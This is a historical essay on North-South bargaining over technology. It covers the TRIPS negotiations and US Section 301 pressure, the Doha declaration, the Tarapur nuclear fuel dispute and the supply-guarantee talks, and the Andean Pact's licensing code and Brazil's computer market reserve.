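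Patents fitted awkwardly into GATT, which existed to remove barriers to trade. The European Commission wanted only an agreement on counterfeit goods. In 1986 the US Trade Representative, Clayton Yeutter, told Pratt and the head of IBM that other rich countries' governments were under no pressure from their own industries. Thirteen American companies, including Pfizer, IBM and DuPont, then formed a committee to build that pressure, and sent delegations to Europe in June and Japan in August.

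By late 1987 the Commission also wanted a full agreement. In June 1988 the American, European and Japanese business federations published a blueprint of almost a hundred pages that called for patents on every kind of product. A WIPO study that year found that 49 of the Paris Convention's 98 members did not grant patents on medicines.

Trade ministers had meanwhile opened the Uruguay Round of GATT talks at Punta del Este in September 1986. Their declaration on intellectual property mentioned trade in counterfeit goods and allowed negotiators to "elaborate as appropriate new rules and disciplines". Jayashree Watal, who negotiated for India in 1989 and 1990, recalls in *WTO TRIPS Agreement* (2025) that most developing countries thought the talks would be about counterfeits. India was concentrating on keeping trade in services out of the round.

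The Group of 77 kept making its case at UNCTAD. *G77 Assail TRIPS Moves, Urge Finalisation of Code* (Raghavan 1989) reports that in January 1989 the group's spokesman there asked the rich countries to finish the technology code and the Paris revision instead. The European Community replied that it would not be useful for the meeting to take up specific issues in the trade talks. The group repeated its request in April 1991 (Raghavan 1991), when negotiators at GATT had nearly finished their text on patents.

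### How the Brazil-India group came apart

Ten countries held out against a full agreement on intellectual property at GATT: Argentina, Brazil, Cuba, Egypt, India, Nicaragua, Nigeria, Peru, Tanzania and Yugoslavia. They argued that WIPO should handle patents and UNCTAD should handle technology transfer. GATT worked by consensus, so holding out worked as long as the United States and Europe disagreed. Once those two agreed, the ten had no fallback position. Between 1987 and 1990 the negotiating group received 97 working papers, of which developing countries wrote only 19.

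The group's members also wanted other things from the round. Argentina and Brazil, for example, belonged to the Cairns Group of farm exporters, which hoped to open European markets to their products. At WIPO, the two countries had not had to weigh patent rules against farm exports.

The United States dealt with countries one at a time through its own trade law. Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974 let the president retaliate against unfair foreign practices. In 1984 Congress added weak protection of intellectual property to the grounds for retaliation and let the Trade Representative open cases without waiting for a company to complain. The 1984 law also let the president consider a country's patent and copyright rules when deciding whether its goods could enter duty-free under the Generalised System of Preferences, a scheme for poorer countries based on an idea from UNCTAD. A 1988 amendment,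 known as Special 301, required the Trade Representative to publish a yearly list of the countries with the worst intellectual property protection.

Drahos and Braithwaite give these cases and penalties up to 1994:

| Country | Section 301 cases on intellectual property | Trade penalty |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 1985 | None |
| Brazil | 1985, 1987, 1993 | Tariff increases of $39 million, October 1988 to July 1990 |
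| Mexico | None | Duty-free benefits of $50 million, 1987 |
| Argentina | 1988 | None |
| Thailand | 1990, 1991 | Duty-free benefits of $165 million, 1989 |
| India | 1991 | Duty-free benefits of $80 million, 1992 |
| China | 1991, 1994 | None |
| Taiwan | 1992 | None |

The sums were small, and only one of the eleven cases ended in punitive tariffs. But governments could not know which case that would be. Each spring, as the deadline for the annual list approached, they rushed through a new law or jailed a few counterfeiters.

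South Korea settled first. The Trade Representative opened a case against it on 4 November 1985, and on 28 August 1986, three weeks before the Punta del Este meeting, Korea signed an agreement covering patents, trade marks and copyright. Korea depended heavily on exports and was not one of the ten. A former American negotiator later called the agreement the blueprint for the other agreements and for GATT. In 1988 the American companies' committee visited Korea, Hong Kong and Singapore to argue that their interests differed from those of India and Brazil. Korea, Taiwan, Hong Kong and Singapore had all passed intellectual property laws, but in January 1988 President Reagan announced that they would still lose their duty-free benefits the next year.

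Brazil had the costliest dispute. The 1985 case was about computers, but the one opened in 1987 was about its refusal to patent medicines. On 20 October 1988 the United States, which accounted for nearly a quarter of Brazil's trade, raised tariffs on Brazilian paper products, some drugs and consumer electronics. The tariffs therefore hurt paper exporters, who had no stake in the policy on medicines. Brazil complained to GATT, and some American trade experts agreed that the tariffs were illegal, but the rules then let the United States block a ruling. In June 1990 Brazil's president promised to seek a law on drug patents, and the tariffs ended on 2 July. That year a Brazilian negotiator told an Indian colleague, "I am only here to observe".

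The group had already lost the main argument. At a mid-term review in April 1989, ministers agreed that the talks would cover standards for protecting intellectual property and the settlement of disputes between governments. Earlier that month India had missed an informal meeting of developing countries. S. P. Shukla, its ambassador to GATT, said afterwards that other delegations had come to see India's firmness as a facade without political support in Delhi. GATT staff encouraged these doubts by describing India as isolated, and Brazil began to worry about relying on it.

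Watal's memoir gives some reason to think the doubts were justified. She writes that India's government began to analyse intellectual property seriously as a trade matter only in May 1989, a month after the review. By then, India had been leading the opposition for more than two years.

The first Special 301 list also came out that May. It named five of the ten, with Brazil and India in the more serious category and Argentina, Egypt and Yugoslavia below them. Washington demanded, among other things, their "constructive participation" in the multilateral talks. The list came too late to have caused the April decision, but the law behind it and the tariffs on Brazil were already known. In April, at least, poor preparation and mistrust seem to have hurt the group as much as sanctions did.

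### The agreement of 1994

In May 1990 fourteen developing countries submitted a text drafted with UNCTAD's help. It mostly left the rules to national law, whereas rich countries had submitted detailed articles. Watal, writing in The WIPO Journal, suggests that specific proposals, such as a patent term of fifteen years, would have given negotiators something to compromise on. The director-general of GATT issued a complete draft in December 1991, and few of its terms on intellectual property changed afterwards. Ministers signed the Agreement on Trade-Related Aspects of Intellectual Property Rights, or TRIPS, in Marrakesh on 15 April 1994, and it took effect on 1 January 1995.

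TRIPS sets minimum standards for copyright, trade marks, designs, chip layouts, trade secrets and patents. Countries must grant patents in almost every field, including medicines, for twenty years from the application date. An owner who imports the product now counts as working the patent, so the developing countries lost the central point of the Paris talks. Governments must provide ways to enforce these rights, and a country that breaks the rules may face trade sanctions. Every member of the new World Trade Organization (WTO) has to accept TRIPS. In the business blueprint of 1988, only willing states were expected to join a code at first, but by 1994 a country that refused the patent rules had to give up the trade rules as well.

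The developing countries did save some useful things, most importantly the freedom to issue compulsory licences, now in Article 31. The United States wanted to allow these licences only where a court or authority had found a breach of competition law, or in a declared national emergency. It wanted looser rules for governments' own use of patents, which American law already allowed. Around October 1990 Watal tried to build an alliance of Commonwealth countries whose laws, like India's, came from British patent law. The alliance collapsed because the United States put pressure on Australia and others, and governments in South-East Asia and Latin America were afraid to side with India.

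India then proposed a single article for both kinds of use, with the same conditions and no limit on the grounds. Under this proposal, any tight condition the United States imposed on other countries' licences would also bind its own agencies. The European Community, Japan and Canada supported the idea, leaving the United States as the only one of the four largest trading powers that did not.

Article 40 lets governments act against licence terms that abuse patents and harm competition. The developing countries had asked for a list of fourteen practices that would always be wrong. That list probably came from the technology code, which also listed fourteen, since UNCTAD worked on both texts. The final article gives only a few examples, including exclusive grant-backs and clauses that stop a licensee challenging a patent. It also requires harm to competition, so it doesn't help a government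 that wants to strike down a clause because it slows the country's development. Still, Watal points out that this was the first binding treaty in which rich countries accepted a right to control such terms.

Article 66.2 obliges rich countries to give their firms and institutions incentives to transfer technology to the least developed countries. Its wording is mandatory, unlike most of what Group B had accepted in the technology code, but it fixes no amount and lets each government choose the incentives. Rich countries gave up little by agreeing to it. A European official told Drahos and Braithwaite that with a country like Bangladesh "you have nothing to win and nothing to lose", because it could not copy products well. The least developed countries also received a long delay before they had to apply the agreement, and WTO members have since extended that delay.

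The TRIPS agreement was less harmful to India than many Indians had feared. Hundreds of thousands of farmers had protested against patents on seeds, and newspapers expected the price of medicines to soar. Because TRIPS does not define an invention, India was later able to refuse patents on minor changes to existing drugs. Watal reports that the subject has been relatively quiet in the thirty years since. She was one of the negotiators and so has an interest in this account, but it is hard to reconcile with Drahos and Braithwaite's description of TRIPS as a health disaster for countries that import patented goods.

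### Doha

The developing countries recovered some ground in 2001. About forty drug companies had sued the South African government over a law that let it import patented medicines from wherever they were cheapest. AIDS was killing people across southern Africa, and campaigners in rich countries took up the issue, whereas in the 1980s the only outside experts in the talks had come from industry and the Western public had largely accepted the companies' claims of piracy. In April 2001 the companies dropped the case, and African governments asked the WTO for a special discussion of patents and medicines.

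This time the developing countries agreed on a common text early and kept to it. A month before ministers met in Doha, the United States, Japan, Switzerland, Canada and Australia offered only general language, and they wanted to limit the declaration to AIDS and other epidemics. The Doha declaration of November 2001 covered public health more widely. It confirmed that every member may issue compulsory licences and decide the grounds for them.

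Watal measures success by how much of a side's opening position survives into the final text. By that measure, she counts the Doha declaration as a success for developing countries and TRIPS as mostly a failure for some of them. But the declaration mainly confirmed rights already in TRIPS, so it depended on the article that India had helped to rewrite in 1990. Meanwhile, the United States had returned to dealing with countries one at a time. Its 2000 trade agreement with Jordan required stronger patent protection than TRIPS, and Sell notes that later agreements of this kind narrowed the conditions for compulsory licences.

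### Coercion and changed ideas

Drahos and Braithwaite write that American trade power crushed the developing countries' resistance, although their history also gives weight to lobbying and to governments' ignorance of what they were signing. Daniel Drezner, an American political scientist, has a simpler theory that a country's bargaining strength over global rules comes from the size of its home market. Sell (2010), in *The rise and rule of a trade-based strategy*, objects that the United States already had a huge market in 1979, when it failed to get a code on counterfeit goods, and throughout the Paris talks.

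On her account, the change was in American law, where Section 301 and its amendments let officials restrict a particular country's access to the American market over a particular policy. Brazil and India at first thought they were choosing between GATT and WIPO, where they could block anything. By the late 1980s the choice was between GATT and Special 301. An agreement with common rules looked better than facing Washington alone, and some governments hoped it would end the unilateral threats. This explains the timing better than market size does, but it is still an explanation based on coercion.

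Sell argues that ideas mattered in both the United States and developing countries. In *Private Power, Public Law* (2003), she argues that the companies succeeded partly through expertise and framing. They persuaded American officials that patents, which courts had long treated as monopolies, were a matter of free trade. Her article in The WIPO Journal describes how, after the debt crisis, developing-country governments that had once tried to control foreign investment competed to attract it, and investors asked for stronger patents.

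Coercion best explains Brazil's case, since Brazil promised the law while under tariffs, and the tariffs ended within weeks. It is a poor explanation for India, whose negotiator told Drahos and Braithwaite that his country hardly cared about the 1991 case, because it had a large home market and no politician could be seen giving way to an American drug company. India began to open its economy in 1991, and by the time it accepted TRIPS it wanted to belong to the new trade organisation. Korea is harder to classify. Its officials later called intellectual property a matter of survival, and Samsung built up thousands of patents, but this enthusiasm came after Washington had extracted the agreement.

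In 2001, developing countries united at Doha to defend their right to override patents on medicines, which they would not have done if they had come to believe in strong patents on them. Many of them had instead changed their minds about trade and foreign investment. They wanted to join the WTO for those reasons, and American pressure had made patent protection a condition of joining. Sell is therefore right that both coercion and ideas mattered, though the most important ideas in developing countries were about trade and investment, not patents.

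Neither explanation accounts well for the details of the text. *The Making of the TRIPS Agreement* (Watal and Taubman, 2015) collects memoirs by negotiators from both sides. In the foreword, the WTO's director-general, Roberto Azevêdo, argues that large parts of the agreement came from disputes among rich countries, or from alliances between rich and poor ones. The WTO has reason to prefer that version, but Article 31 supports it. After failing to form a Commonwealth alliance, India kept its compulsory licences because it found a proposal that Europe, Japan and Canada also liked.

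## Nuclear supply guarantees and the Tarapur fuel dispute

Western governments resisted the technology code and the changes to patent law mainly to protect their companies' earnings. Countries that imported nuclear technology wanted a promise that suppliers would not cut off a customer that had kept its side of the deal. Exporting governments also had a security reason to refuse, because the fuel and equipment used to generate electricity can help a country build a bomb. The United States had given India such a promise in writing for its nuclear power station at Tarapur, north of Bombay, but Congress then passed a law that overrode it.

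### Article IV and India's nuclear test

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire any. They also agreed to safeguards, the inspections and accounting that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. In return, article IV gave members a right to take part in "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful uses.

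David Fischer's *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency*, written after his long career there, records that West Germany, Japan and Italy pressed for commitments that the treaty would not block their access to enrichment and reprocessing. Enrichment raises the share of uranium atoms that split easily, and reprocessing extracts plutonium from used fuel. Both can produce reactor fuel or bomb material.

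Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty was legally binding, but it named no supplier, quantity or price, so a member that could not buy what it wanted would have struggled to prove a breach. India had not joined the treaty and could not invoke the article, so it relied on separate agreements with individual suppliers.

On 18 May 1974 India set off an underground nuclear explosion at Pokharan, in Rajasthan. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use, and that probably used some American heavy water, a liquid this type of reactor needs. Canada's safeguards covered the reactor only while it burned Canadian fuel, so once India could use its own uranium, only the promise of peaceful use remained. India said it had kept this promise because the test was a "peaceful nuclear explosion", but Canada called it a breach.

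Later that year the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to organise the exporters. Some fifteen governments, which became known as the Nuclear Suppliers Group, first met in London in 1975. Under the group's first guidelines, of September 1977, exporters were to insist on IAEA safeguards at any plant a customer built with transferred technology, and to allow re-exports only with the original exporter's consent. They were also to show restraint in selling enrichment and reprocessing technology, and in practice authorised sales stopped completely. France had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and took part only on condition that the group met in private. This secrecy made several importers more suspicious of the group.

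The guidelines treated treaty members and outsiders alike. Some members complained that this contradicted article IV, because they had accepted inspections in return for access and now had no better claim to it than India.

### Fuel for Tarapur

Much of the official record of the dispute is in the U.S. Senate's *Whether to Ship Nuclear Fuel to India for the Tarapur Power Reactors* (1980), the transcript of two days of hearings. In 1963 the United States agreed to supply all the enriched uranium that the two American reactors at Tarapur would need over their expected thirty-year life. India agreed to use only American fuel in them, to accept safeguards, and not to reprocess the used fuel without American consent. After its 1974 nuclear test, India added an explicit promise to use the fuel only for the power station. By 1980 the United States had supplied more than 200 tons, and American officials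 accepted that India had met its obligations under the agreement.

Fuel deliveries began to run late while the US Congress was working on a new law. In March 1978 the government told the Indian Parliament (1978) that work on the law had delayed a 7.6-tonne consignment due the previous September, although President Carter had promised members of Parliament in January that the fuel would come.

Carter signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act on 10 March 1978. The act required full-scope safeguards for nuclear exports to any country without nuclear weapons. These safeguards cover all of a country's peaceful nuclear activities, not only those that rely on imports. India had safeguards at Tarapur and on other foreign material, but not at several plants it had developed itself. It said it would accept full-scope safeguards when all other states, including the nuclear powers, did the same.

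India had not agreed to such a condition in 1963. Carter's officials had opposed imposing it on countries that had built reactors in the belief that American fuel would be available, so Congress made it easier for the president to waive. The original bill would also have applied the condition to all exports after eighteen months. Congress instead applied it to licence applications filed after 10 September 1979, and to earlier ones if the first shipment "would occur" after 10 March 1980.

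An American company applied in September 1978 and August 1979 for licences to ship fuel to Tarapur. Each shipment was a year's supply, and together they came to about 38 tons. Both applications met the first deadline, but the American government took so long over them that the second deadline passed. India had already run the reactors below capacity to save fuel, and by August 1979 it had almost no fresh fuel left.

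On 16 May 1980 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses nuclear exports, decided it could not approve the shipments. In its view, no fuel could leave after 10 March without full-scope safeguards, whatever had caused the delay. State Department lawyers replied that Congress had added the March date only to stop exporters applying early for many years' worth of fuel. President Carter overruled the commission on 19 June, as the law allowed. Congress could block the shipments only if both houses voted to do so. The House of Representatives did in September, but the Senate narrowly declined.

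At the hearings, Warren Christopher, the deputy secretary of state, explained why the administration wanted to ship the fuel. India had said it would consider itself bound by the 1963 agreement only as long as the United States supplied the fuel. If supply ended, India might reprocess the used fuel or become the first country to withdraw a plant from IAEA safeguards. The Soviet Union, which had just invaded Afghanistan, had offered to supply Tarapur instead.

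Henry Rowen, a professor at Stanford, told the senators that the used fuel contained over 1,000 kilograms of plutonium. He called it a "hostage" and described India's position as blackmail. He argued that sending the fuel would not bring lasting protection, because the agreement would expire in 1993 and leave India free to do as it liked. Senator Abraham Ribicoff warned that other countries would ask for the same exemption. When Christopher said that these two shipments would set no precedent, the chairman answered that his reasons "as easily could be given next year".

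The transcript shows that India's leverage came more from what it could do with fuel it already had than from the written promise of supply. Most of the reasons Christopher gave for shipping the fuel were Indian obligations that the United States did not want to lose.

That leverage secured Carter's approval but not a lasting supply. The Lok Sabha's *Reported Decision of United States Government to Terminate Nuclear Fuel Supply Agreement* (1981) records an April 1981 debate in which members of India's lower house questioned the foreign minister, P. V. Narasimha Rao. In October 1982, Rao told the upper house that Washington had proposed in July that France take over the supply, if India agreed (Rajya Sabha 1982). The French fuel arrived in May 1983.

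### A second supplier and a later law

French fuel kept the reactors running, but India had promised to use only American fuel, so it could not turn to France without either getting American consent or breaching the agreement. The United States had reason to consent, because French supply let it obey its own law without giving India grounds to abandon safeguards.

France was a useful substitute because its terms differed from America's. According to the Wilson Center's *From the Peaceful Atom to the Peaceful Explosion*, France's atomic energy commission sent India a congratulatory telegram after the 1974 test, while its foreign ministry began to renegotiate nuclear contracts. At the IAEA in September 1980, France supported guaranteed supply at a reasonable price, with peaceful use of whatever the supplier transferred. It did not then demand full-scope safeguards.

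The difference ended after inspectors discovered a secret weapons programme in Iraq in 1991 and the Nuclear Suppliers Group adopted full-scope safeguards as a common condition of export. Down To Earth's *France stops supply of uranium* (1993) reported that France would end deliveries when its arrangement with India ran out that October. Some Indian officials thought this was a ploy to make India sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

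French fuel did not end India's dependence on the United States, because the reactors were American and needed American parts. The commission had refused licences for parts as well as fuel in 1980. In September 1983, four months after the French delivery, Americans were still arguing over assurances about spare parts that their secretary of state had given India (*Who's a Nuclear Threat*, Rohini Nilekani Philanthropies, 1983). The Soviet Union never supplied fuel to Tarapur, but its offer to do so helped India in 1980 by giving Carter's officials another reason to ship fuel.

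The 1963 agreement was still in force when the United States stopped supplying fuel. Rao told parliament the problem was the "inability" of the American government to deliver. Foreign customers can lose their supply this way when the supplier's government changes its rules, as foreign users of Anthropic's models did in June 2026.

Euratom, the European Community's nuclear body, did better than India against the same law. The law required the United States to renegotiate almost all its nuclear agreements, mostly to gain more control over reprocessing. Euratom refused, and to keep supplies flowing, successive presidents signed a waiver every year until the agreement expired in 1995. The comparison is imperfect, since Euratom's members without nuclear weapons already had full-scope safeguards, and India was resisting a larger demand. But Switzerland, which was also a treaty member, had trouble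 getting American consent to reprocess its fuel. Euratom's greater weight as a customer and a group of allies probably explains part of the difference.

### The Committee on Assurances of Supply

Importers also looked for a guarantee that would not depend on one supplier's goodwill. In 1977 Carter had invited about forty countries to study which ways of making and using nuclear fuel carried the least risk of spreading weapons. The study ended in February 1980 and recommended long-term assurances of supply, linked to safeguards. That June the IAEA's board set up the Committee on Assurances of Supply to work out how to make supply "more predictable", in line with "mutually acceptable considerations of non-proliferation".

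About fifty countries took part, and they agreed to make every effort to decide by consensus. The United Nations' *Preparation of the Conference* (1982) describes the committee's two working groups. One merged members' draft principles into a single text. The other looked for a way to help customers in an emergency, starting from a paper by Yugoslavia, a leading non-aligned state. By April 1982 the committee had found widely acceptable wording on several points, provided members could agree on the whole package, and it reported good prospects for a consensus.

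The members disagreed most about the conditions. The main suppliers wanted safeguards at least on a customer's imports and on any nuclear material it produced with them. The United States, Canada, Australia and the Scandinavian countries required full-scope safeguards. Importers outside the treaty wanted as few restrictions as possible, and Fischer writes that some would happily have done without safeguards. Even treaty members, which had already accepted full-scope safeguards, resented the 1978 law. Several saw it as an arbitrary American demand to change signed contracts, backed by a threat to break them if the customer refused.

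The committee never agreed on its principles. In Fischer's judgement it "has little to show for its pains".

### The Geneva conference of 1987

Developing countries pursued the same aim at the General Assembly, where they held a majority. In December 1977, three months after the suppliers' guidelines, the Assembly adopted four principles, which the United Nations' *Draft Report of the Conference* (1987) reproduces. The principles were that nuclear energy was important to many countries' development, that every state had the right to develop it according to its own priorities, that all states should have access to the technology "without discrimination", and that cooperation should take place under "agreed and appropriate" safeguards, which the IAEA would apply without discrimination.

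The Assembly passed this by consensus, probably because each side could read it in its own way. An American official could hold that appropriate safeguards for a country without nuclear weapons meant full-scope safeguards. An Indian official could reply that safeguards were discriminatory unless the nuclear powers had to accept them too.

In 1980 the Assembly decided to hold a conference on the principles and planned it for August 1983, but postponed it because the preparatory committee could not agree on an agenda. The deadlock eased in 1984, when the committee accepted an agenda item that tied the principles to "mutually acceptable considerations of non-proliferation", the phrase from the Vienna committee's mandate. Members also reached an understanding that the conference would decide on the principles by consensus, so developing countries gave up using their majority on the subject they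 cared about most.

A working group then met for four rounds without approving a report. On 15 January 1987 developing countries submitted the Group of 77's five-page *Draft Set of Principles Universally Acceptable for International Co-operation* (1987). Four days later the United States responded with a 73-page document it called a *preliminary submission of references on Principles Universally Acceptable* (1987).

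The conference met in Geneva from 23 March to 10 April 1987, with 106 states present. Its president, Mohamed Shaker of Egypt, asked delegates to work from the four principles of 1977. They failed to agree on new ones, and Fischer calls the results meagre. Cooperation on nuclear safety went better in those years because, after the Chernobyl accident in April 1986, exporters also wanted the IAEA to do more.

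### The case against a guarantee

The suppliers had good reason to refuse an unconditional guarantee. Canada's experience had shown that a customer could accumulate plutonium under a promise of peaceful use and then decide for itself what counted as peaceful. Losing fuel was one of the few penalties a country risked by testing a bomb, and an unconditional guarantee would have removed it. It would also have weakened the treaty, since countries would have had less reason to accept inspection of all their plants if India could buy the same fuel with only some of its plants open to inspection. The case grew stronger after the discovery that Iraq, a treaty member, had run a secret programme that relied heavily on imported parts for enrichment plants, mostly from countries in the Suppliers Group.

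Refusing supply also risked spreading nuclear technology. Carter's officials had warned Congress in 1977 that conditions imposed by one country would lead customers to look for other suppliers or build their own plants. India already had plants without safeguards, so its case cannot prove that warning right, but losing American fuel did not persuade it to place those plants under safeguards. However, by 1995 every importer except India, Israel and Pakistan had accepted full-scope safeguards. Many countries had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty for other reasons, so the export rules explain only part of this result.

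A guarantee limited to countries with full-scope safeguards would have answered the security objection. But it would have given India nothing, and under the consensus rule any importer outside the treaty could block it. The United States would probably have disliked it too, because a firm guarantee would have stopped Congress from adding conditions later, as it did in 1978 to agreements with both India and treaty members.

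Most importers eventually got secure supplies from the market. Demand for new nuclear plants in most Western countries had fallen sharply by the early 1980s, and it almost disappeared after Chernobyl. By 1995 countries with full-scope safeguards had no difficulty buying fuel or reactors. India got an exception in October 2008, when it signed a civil nuclear agreement with the United States. It had agreed to separate its civil plants from its military ones but did not have to open the military plants to inspection.

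## National controls on imported technology in the Andean Pact, Brazil and India

A government could seek better terms for technology without waiting for a United Nations code. It could refuse to approve a licence, or keep a foreign company out of its market until the company offered more. Its gains depended on how much companies wanted access to that market and whether a neighbouring country would offer them an easier deal. Five South American countries adopted common rules to try to stop companies playing them off against one another. Brazil and India relied on the size of their own markets.

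### Decision 24

Bolivia, Chile, Colombia, Ecuador and Peru founded the Andean Pact in May 1969 to create a common market behind a high common tariff. Venezuela joined in 1974. The Colombian economist Miguel Urrutia explains in *Colombia and the Andean Group* that the tariff would also have protected foreign companies with factories inside the market, and that the members wanted their own firms to benefit. At the end of 1970 they therefore adopted Decision 24, a common code for foreign investment and technology licences. Elmer Staats (1977), the head of the US Congress's audit office, reported to Congress in *U.S. Direct Investment in South America's Andean Common Market* that the code was also meant to stop members outbidding one another for foreign capital and technology.

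The evidence behind the licensing rules appears in the Junta del Acuerdo de Cartagena's *Policies relating to technology of the countries of the Andean Pact* (1971). The Junta, the Pact's permanent staff in Lima, which Vaitsos advised, collected 451 licences from the five countries. In Bolivia, Colombia, Ecuador and Peru, 200 of the 247 contracts with information on exports banned exports completely, and in Chile 117 of 162 did. A common market could do little for firms whose licences forbade them to sell to neighbouring countries. The Junta also found that a fairly large firm in Medellín, Colombia, got much the same terms as a smaller one in Cochabamba, Bolivia. It concluded that all firms in the region were too weak to bargain well alone and that governments had to bargain for them.

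*Decisión 24* (1970), by the Comisión del Acuerdo de Cartagena, the Pact's governing body, required every firm that wanted foreign technology to submit the contract to a government agency. The agency estimated what the technology would contribute, for example from its likely profits. The contract had to price each element separately, as Vaitsos had advised, and include an end date.

The agency had to reject contracts that limited the volume of production, banned competing technologies, let the seller fix resale prices or handed the buyer's improvements to the seller. It also had to reject contracts that charged for unused patents or gave the seller an option to buy the firm. It could accept forced purchases of materials only in exceptional cases and at world prices. It could accept export bans only in exceptional cases, and never for trade inside the Pact.

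Colombia had already tried this kind of screening. Between 1967 and June 1971 its royalty committee examined 395 contracts, rejected 61 and approved the rest after renegotiating them. It cut royalties by about 40 per cent, or roughly $8 million a year, which was as much as Chile reported paying for technology in total. In late 1970 and early 1971 it also removed all the export bans and nine-tenths of the forced purchases from the contracts it reviewed.

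The Junta had proposed Decision 24 and had an interest in showing that screening worked, but it admitted that some sellers and buyers got round the committee with unwritten "gentlemen's agreements". Parent companies could also still give orders to their subsidiaries.

Decision 24 went further than the committee on payments between related companies. Suppose a foreign drug company invests $1 million in a wholly owned factory in Bogotá and charges the factory $50,000 a year to use its formulas. The charge would reduce the factory's taxable profit in Colombia, even though the money stays within the group. Article 21 forbade both the payment and the tax deduction, so the $50,000 stayed in the factory's profit, where Colombia could tax it. The company could then send home profits of up to 14 per cent of its investment each year, or $140,000.

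The parent could still get the money out by charging the factory $50,000 more for ingredients. Vaitsos had found that overcharging already brought foreign drug companies in Colombia far more than royalties did. The ban gave them a reason to do more of it. Under Decision 24, governments had to monitor the prices of imported materials, but the Junta thought price comparisons were probably meaningless for specialised products, which had no standard price.

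The members also used their common market as leverage over ownership. New foreign companies had to sell a majority of their shares to local investors, within fifteen years in Chile, Colombia and Peru and within twenty in Bolivia and Ecuador. Existing foreign companies had to do so only if they wanted to sell across the Pact at the lower internal tariffs. Companies that exported at least 80 per cent of their output outside the Pact were exempt.

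Companies had only a weak reason to sell their shares, because the members were slow to open their markets to one another. Staats cites a study for the State Department which found that only about 27 per cent of trade within the Pact was subject to gradual tariff cuts. Most of that trade was in unprocessed food and raw materials.

### Chile's exit and the end of the common rules

Members applied the code unevenly from the start. Staats found that governments used the code's exceptions to fit the rules to their own policies. Urrutia notes that Chile, Peru and Bolivia already had tougher national rules, so the duty to sell shares changed the law mainly in Colombia. He thinks Chile and Peru wanted Colombia bound because investors might otherwise have put their money there and sold into the other markets.

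In September 1973 the Chilean armed forces overthrew President Allende. Within four months, the military government announced that it would cut import barriers (Sáez 2023). Chile left the Pact on 30 October 1976, objecting to both the investment code and the planned common tariff. Urrutia argues that Chile's real objection was to the tariff and that it used the code as an excuse, because Chilean businessmen would support an end to controls on foreign capital but many would oppose cheap imports. Sáez also attributes the exit to trade policy.

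The other members' trade policies were also diverging. The International Development Research Centre's *Briefing of the Andean Pact* (1976) describes Colombia opening its market to imports while Venezuela and Peru relied on high protection. Colombia had proposed several changes to Decision 24 to keep Chile in the pact. Chile's departure is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears that competition for investment splits a coalition.

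In November 1976, after Chile had left the Andean Pact, the remaining members raised the ceiling on profits sent abroad from 14 to 20 per cent of the investment. They also let companies reinvest 7 per cent of their capital a year without approval, instead of 5, but kept the rest of the Pact's foreign investment code. Thornton (1983), in *Since the Breakup*, judged that they had made the code more flexible without changing its basic outlook. Chile kept loosening its own investment law, and Thornton thought it had lost control over its development as a result.

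The code's effect on investment is hard to judge from the figures. American direct investment in four of the six countries fell from $4.6 billion in 1965 to $4.2 billion in 1975, according to Staats, while in Latin America as a whole it rose from $13 billion to $22.2 billion between 1970 and 1975. Investors disliked the code, but several Andean governments had also been nationalising foreign mines and oil companies, which would have reduced the total regardless of the licensing rules.

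By the mid-1980s all five governments wanted foreign money. On 13 May 1987, after nearly three years of talks, their trade ministers replaced Decision 24. "Foreign investment is better than foreign debt", Venezuela's finance minister told The Christian Science Monitor (*In need of foreign investment, Andean Pact nations say, `Yankee come back'*). The newspaper reported that local business groups had caused much of the delay, holding up the signing in Venezuela for three months. Some of these groups presumably valued a rule that kept foreign competitors out.

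*Decisión 220* (1987), by the Comisión del Acuerdo de Cartagena, kept the screening of contracts and the whole list of forbidden clauses, although the newspaper described the new agreement as "gutting" Decision 24 and reported that the duty to sell shares was the only common rule left. The members dropped the screening and the list only in March 1991, in Decision 291 (English text published by WIPO).

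| Rule | Decision 24 (1970) | Decision 220 (1987) | Decision 291 (1991) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licences | Government must approve them | Government must approve them | Government registers and evaluates them under national law |
| Listed clauses | Members must refuse them | Members must refuse them | Members "may bear in mind" that contracts should not contain them |
| Royalties from subsidiary to parent | Forbidden | Allowed in approved cases | Allowed in approved cases |
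| Profits sent abroad each year | 14 per cent of the investment, 20 per cent from 1976 | 20 per cent, or more if a member agrees | No common ceiling |
| Sale of a majority to local investors | Within 15 or 20 years | Within 30 or 37 years, and only for companies that want the Pact's lower tariffs | No longer required |

Under the 1991 text, members still had to refuse export bans except in special cases, perhaps because such bans would have blocked the trade the Pact existed to promote.

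The Andean Pact kept its full membership for less than six years, but the core of its rules lasted about twenty. Apart from Chile, the members relaxed the rules together instead of abandoning them one by one. But they could not stop investors from going to other regions. In 1987 diplomats and businessmen thought Mexico and the Far East offered better opportunities, and China, India and Canada had all recently introduced incentives for investors. By then, debts, inflation and guerrilla wars in the Andean countries were also keeping investors away, regardless of the rules on royalties.

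### Brazil's reserved market for small computers

Brazil had a much larger market than any Andean country and used it to build a computer industry. From the late 1970s the government reserved the market for small computers for Brazilian-owned companies, while IBM and other foreign firms went on selling large ones. The government's Special Secretariat of Informatics decided what firms could import and make. In 1984 Congress put the reserve into law for eight years. Seward explains in *The Trajectory of Brazilian State Autonomy III* that the reserve survived the return to democracy because the parties that took power from the military in 1985 had backed the law.

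SUNS's *Brazil-U.S. Talks on Informatics* (1986), a news report from Rio de Janeiro, says the industry's annual sales grew from $200 million in 1978 to $2.3 billion by the mid-1980s, while the American share fell from 95 to 50 per cent. These figures imply that American sales still rose about sixfold, from $190 million to some $1.15 billion.

On 7 September 1985 the American government announced a Section 301 investigation of Brazil's computer policy. Brazil's foreign ministry issued a note of regret, which Brazil circulated to GATT's members as *United States Investigation of Brazilian Informatics Law and Practices* (GATT, 1985). American officials threatened penalties on Brazilian exports such as shoes and clothing.

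When the two sides met in Paris in 1986, the Brazilians were cordial but conceded nothing on the law itself, according to an American account in CIA files. They did say that the government had "no present intention" of extending the reserve beyond 1992 or applying it to other industries, such as medicines. The mention of medicines may have mattered more to Washington than the date, since other industries could have copied a successful reserve.

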